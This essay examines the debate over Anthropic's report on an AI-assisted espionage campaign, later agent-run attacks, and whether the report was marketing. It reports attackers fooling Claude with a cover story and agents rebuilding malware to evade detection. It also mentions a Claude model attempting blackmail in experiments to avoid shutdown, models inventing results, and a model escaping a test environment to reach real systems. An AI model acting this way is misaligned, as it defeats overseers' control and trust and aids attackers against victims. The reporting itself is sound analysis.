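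The best comparison came from lmeyerov, who works on AI agents for investigating attacks. One of the commercial testing services lmeyerov had in mind, Xbow, was ranked first on HackerOne, a platform where companies pay people to find flaws in their systems. Those are live systems, so this is much closer to what GTG-1002 did than a laboratory exercise. lmeyerov has a commercial interest in the field, but others can check a public ranking. The comparison also makes the campaign look less new, because if legitimate firms were already doing this, the main difference was that the attackers didn't have permission.

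delusional and thoroughburro replied that djnn's complaint was about missing evidence, which requires no opinion on what agents can do. They were right about djnn's argument, though plausibility still has some value. A claim that agents already do similar work needs less evidence than a claim that they have done something unheard of, so lmeyerov's comparison should make a reader more willing to believe that Claude did a large part of the attack. It can't help anyone choose between 50 percent and 90 percent.

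### Later attacks

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes many more operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that the operating model it had documented in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Some of these attackers used frameworks that anyone can download.

The most autonomous operations ran against several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal supervision. In one, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate accounts in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing "nearly all of the work". In another, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-1002 had about as many targets, but nothing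 suggests that a state was behind the Russian speaker's attack.

A Russian espionage group automated a different part of the job. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents modified and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer caught it. A person still chose each target. As with the 80 to 90 percent figure, this group's share of autonomous work would depend heavily on whether one counted the rebuilding or the targeting.

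Anthropic was more careful about autonomy here than it had been ten months earlier. It noted that people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them. It also treated autonomy and harm as separate, because a person had directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. Some of this evidence is easier to check than anything about GTG-1002. Anthropic published technical indicators for several cases, and Microsoft had described in July how the Russian group attacked hotel Wi-Fi users. Outsiders can use these to confirm that an intrusion happened, but not to see how much the AI did.

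Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had earlier judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, and it expected skilled people to stay involved. The GTG-1002 attack does not contradict that forecast, even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, because human operators approved the main steps.

On November 24, 2026, the UK cyber agency warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says organisations in several sectors had reported attackers combining agent frameworks originally designed for authorised testing with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes attackers as increasingly delegating to machines.

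The agency also stressed that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel" and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. This agrees with the critics who called GTG-1002's techniques ordinary. But an AI can run an old attack by itself, so ordinary techniques are not evidence against autonomy. The warning makes it hard to argue that agents are useless to attackers, though few of the sceptics had claimed this. These attacks also happened about a year later, and many used other models.

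NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) a week after that warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a simulated network in which the designers had planted no flaw. By then, there was little doubt that AI could carry out difficult attacks, but a test passed in late 2026 can't show what an older Claude model did in September 2025 or how often its operators had to step in.

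## Was the report marketing?

Many sceptics on Hacker News explained the gaps in Anthropic's evidence by calling the report an advertisement. Some thought Anthropic was showing off Claude's power, and others thought it was selling AI as the defence against a danger AI had created. Others suspected a political purpose, either to bring in rules that would hurt open-weight and Chinese competitors or to win favour in Washington by blaming China. The report fits some of these charges much better than others.

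### Showing off Claude

In the second Hacker News thread, jmkni summed up the message as "Claude is so good Chinese hackers are using it for espionage". It reminded trollbridge of gun advertisements that show frightening people with frightening weapons. Someone in the first thread suggested the slogan "recommended by 4 of 5 state sponsored hackers". Some of Anthropic's wording fits the view that the report was marketing. The company wrote of "multiple firsts" and of AI systems that could do the work of "entire teams of experienced hackers", and it mentioned that its own investigators had used Claude extensively.

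Other passages would make poor advertising. Anthropic thought that rival models could probably be misused in the same way, which gives customers no reason to prefer Claude. Anthropic also admitted that Claude had invented results.

skybrian doubted that "our product is dangerous" could sell anything outside the defence industry. Anthropic had ordinary reasons to publish, skybrian added, since critics would have called silence a cover-up and other AI companies needed to know what to look for. Barrin92 answered that AI companies now have to sell themselves much as defence companies do. They spend so much, and investors value them so highly, that a chatbot which makes people slightly more productive can't justify it. This is a good answer to skybrian's first point, because an investor may take danger as a sign of power even if a customer doesn't. It leaves the second untouched.

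The tactic also has risks. JKCalhoun pointed out that fear could turn the public against AI altogether and lead people to see it as a munition that no private company should control. Something close to that happened in summer 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the White House flagged a security vulnerability, Anthropic disputed how serious it was, and the government responded with export controls that forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks.

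Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing*, published by the news outlet Semafor the day after the announcement, made the most careful case for the charge. She accepted that Anthropic had disrupted a real campaign and argued that disclosing it was still good marketing, so her argument does not depend on the report being false. She argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek made Anthropic look like the leader. She compared the report to an earlier disclosure that Claude had attempted blackmail in experiments to avoid being shut down. In her view, such confessions had strengthened Anthropic's reputation for openness. She also gave opposing evidence, including research suggesting that scandals put buyers off and that vague or repeated disclosures can provoke a backlash. She offered no sales figures or surveys, so her claim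 that the marketing was working is an impression.

ndiddy offered a historical parallel. When the PlayStation 2 came out, ndiddy wrote, Sony planted articles claiming that Iraq was buying thousands of the consoles to build a supercomputer, complete with unnamed military officials repeating Sony's selling points. y-curious asked for evidence that Sony was behind the story. The officials' remarks sounded suspicious to y-curious too, but the United States and Japan really had restricted shipments to Iraq, and people did later link PlayStation 3s together for cheap computing. ndiddy had shown that the story was useful to Sony and had assumed that Sony therefore arranged it. Several commenters made the same jump about Anthropic.

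### Selling the cure

DarkmSparks accused Anthropic of describing an unspecified problem and then asking people to solve it by giving Anthropic money. htrp joked that the company would soon launch "Claude for Cybersecurity". The end of the report fits DarkmSparks's accusation well. Anthropic defended continuing to release models that attackers can misuse by saying that the same abilities make Claude "crucial for cyber defense". It then advised security teams to experiment with AI for detecting threats, finding weaknesses, responding to incidents and automating work in their monitoring centres. DarkmSparks exaggerated, since this advice named no product or price, but the paragraph just before it named Claude.

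htrp's joke came close to the truth about three months later. On February 20, 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities in a customer's code and suggests patches. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity stocks drop after Anthropic debuts Claude Code Security* (2026) reports that shares in several large security companies fell the same day. Anthropic presented the tool as protection against a "new category of AI-powered attacks", according to heise online's *Anthropic launches Claude Code Security*. By April 30, when Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) opened the renamed product to all its Enterprise customers, hundreds of organisations had tried it. The company's website now lists a "Security" app and a "Cybersecurity" page for business customers.

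Anthropic also started several programmes with restricted or free access. *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave organisations that protect critical software early use of Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify, while safeguards on the generally available models block most security work. These professionals do roughly what a commenter in the first thread had tried to imagine, "applying to Anthropic for approval to run certain prompts".

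| 2026 | Offering | Intended users |
|---|---|---|
| February 20 | Claude Code Security | Business customers, in a limited preview |
| April 7 | Project Glasswing | Selected organisations securing critical software |
| April 30 | Claude Security (the renamed tool) | All Enterprise customers |
| October 6 | Expanded Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security professionals |
| October 8 | Cyber Mission | Defenders of infrastructure and open-source software |

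Anthropic launched the Cyber Mission with a service that scans open-source projects for free (Anthropic, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had also offered models and technical support to more than half of the US states.

Anthropic did later sell a defence against the kind of danger it had described, and this is the best supported of the four charges. It's less clear that the company wrote the report to prepare the market. The first product finds flaws in code and proposes patches, which relates to only one of the four uses the report recommended. A company that learned its model could find and exploit flaws would have had reason to warn people and to build such a tool. Selling a remedy for a real problem is not improper either, and security firms have long published research on threats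 that their products address.

### Open-weight models

mark_l_watson suspected that the "story" was an attempt to outlaw Chinese open-weight models in the United States. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar accusation outside the forum. The Decoder reports that Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation after Anthropic published its findings. LeCun told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", according to The Stack. Regulatory capture here means that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep competitors out. LeCun thought Anthropic was using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence".

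LeCun also has an interest in the dispute. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, an open-source AI company that raised €1 billion in a single day, according to TechCentral.ie's *Yann Lecun*. Having an interest doesn't make either LeCun or Anthropic wrong.

The report gives this charge little support. Anthropic wrote of an "urgent need for AI safeguards" and asked for more investment in them, but it proposed no law and did not mention open-weight models. The case would also be hard to use against open-weight models, because the attackers had used a closed American model. An advocate of closed models could reply that Anthropic caught the group only because it could monitor its own service.

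Anthropic's later positions on open-weight models are more relevant. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict these models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Axios reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI lab that declined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a post that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also wrote that barring American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop bad actors.

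Amodei did support three other measures: keeping powerful chips out of China, cracking down on large-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would apply to Claude too, but open-weight developers might find them harder to pass, since Amodei argues that open-weight models are difficult to safeguard and impossible to withdraw. The other two measures would directly slow Chinese competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

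mark_l_watson therefore seems to have been wrong about a ban. The broader suspicion, that Anthropic favours rules which would also help its business, is reasonable. But Amodei says he has held these views for many years, so the company didn't need GTG-1002 to arrive at them.

### Pleasing Washington

prinny_ connected the blame on China to recent warnings from AI companies that China was about to overtake the United States. The aim, prinny_ thought, was to get the US government to step in as a big investor. jimmydoe wrote that Washington had been cold to Anthropic since the company made a wrong bet in 2024, and that Anthropic was now desperate for attention.

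The report fits this charge in one respect, because Anthropic blamed the Chinese state without giving any grounds. It contains no request for public money. jimmydoe was right that relations were poor. On October 14, 2025, a month before the announcement, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

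If Anthropic was courting the government, it failed. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump told all federal agencies to phase out its services, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic unveils new cybersecurity effort amid Iranian digital threat*. Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture in August, Fortune (2026) reported. This doesn't show what Anthropic wanted in November 2025, but its willingness to fight the Pentagon over military use of Claude counts against the idea that it would say anything to please the government.

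JKCalhoun could not see how anyone got from a lack of public evidence to a probable political stunt. woooooo suggested that a company with no idea who was responsible might pick the most convenient label, since nobody blames a company for losing to "superspies". jsnell replied that nobody had hacked Anthropic. That weakens woooooo's point, but the attackers had still got past Claude's safeguards, which is less embarrassing for Anthropic if they worked for a state than if they were amateurs. JKCalhoun accepted that the attacker's identity was open to question, but asked why people also doubted the whole event. A motive for blaming China is a reason to distrust the attribution, but it has little bearing on whether someone used Claude to break into companies.

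### Anthropic's record

Some sceptics cited Anthropic's past claims. The Stack recalled that in 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote that its Opus model could, with "trivial prompting", read source code and identify complex vulnerabilities of the kind advanced attackers use. Sean Heelan, a security researcher, pointed out that Opus appeared to have invented both the bug in Clinton's example and the patch for it. Clinton then said he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

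This is a useful precedent because it also concerned what a Claude model had done in computer security. Like the error about request rates, it appeared in a text for general readers. A milder example is from April 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its post selling Claude Security that Mythos Preview could "match or surpass even elite human experts" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their June analysis, Guru and colleagues described its level as "approaching the most skilled human researchers". Readers have good reason to prefer Anthropic's technical documents to its announcements. Clinton's claim now looks more premature than absurd, since Anthropic sells a tool that does this work and customers have used it to fix real vulnerabilities.

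tw1984 accused Amodei of lying in March 2025, when he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by September. dangoodmanUT replied that he had made a forecast from a reasonably informed position. A failed forecast is a lie only if the forecaster didn't believe it, and tw1984's evidence for that was Amodei's need to raise money. Amodei was too early about programming in general, but by December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. In any case, optimism about the future is a poor guide to whether a company is describing its own past records honestly.

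### Does a motive make the report false?

Anthropic could have gained publicity from a real attack or an invented one, so its interest in publicity doesn't help a reader tell which it was. Inventing one would have been risky, because the company wrote that it had told the authorities and affected organisations, and the authorities could have contradicted it. The motive matters more for choices that even an honest company makes, such as which figure to put first and how strongly to word its claims. Readers should give less weight to unsupported claims like the 80 to 90 percent figure, or to phrases like "fundamental shift", than if they came from a disinterested investigator.

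neilk explained the vagueness without any plan to mislead. Anthropic was a young organisation still working out how to disclose security problems, neilk suggested, and any document that technologists draft and executives finish will read like "word salad". neilk admitted having no inside information. ndiddy had already answered a similar suggestion from another commenter, writing that if Anthropic lacked people who could investigate and write up an attack properly, it was "extremely irresponsible" to publish such large claims about a foreign state. Both could be right, since inexperience would explain a bad report without excusing it.

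The report also contains admissions against Anthropic's interest. A simple cover story had fooled Claude, few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic's systems detected the attack only after it had gone on for some time. A company inventing a story to advertise its safeguards or its model would have had little reason to include all of these.

These admissions would be stronger evidence if they had only hurt Anthropic. If Jones is right, the company gains trust by confessing, and even the account of attackers fooling Claude implies that the model was useful to them. Still, Anthropic has kept publishing facts that are hard to use in a sales pitch. Guru and colleagues reported that 80 percent of the banned accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, one of the company's main products. In July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Security* page, the company disclosed three cases in which a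 Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems. In those cases, nobody had tricked Claude into an espionage campaign and no foreign government was responsible.
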